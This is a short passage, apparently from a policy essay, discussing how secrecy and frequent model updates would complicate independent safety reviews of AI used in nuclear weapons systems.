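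Secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether a review had been thorough, and governments might be as slow to act on its findings as the Pentagon was with the SRAM-A missile. Frequent model updates add a newer problem. If reviewers examine a system every five years and engineers replace its model every six months, nine or ten versions will enter service between reviews. A review would have to limit what engineers may change without another review, which would slow the adoption of AI in nuclear systems and give crews longer to learn each version.
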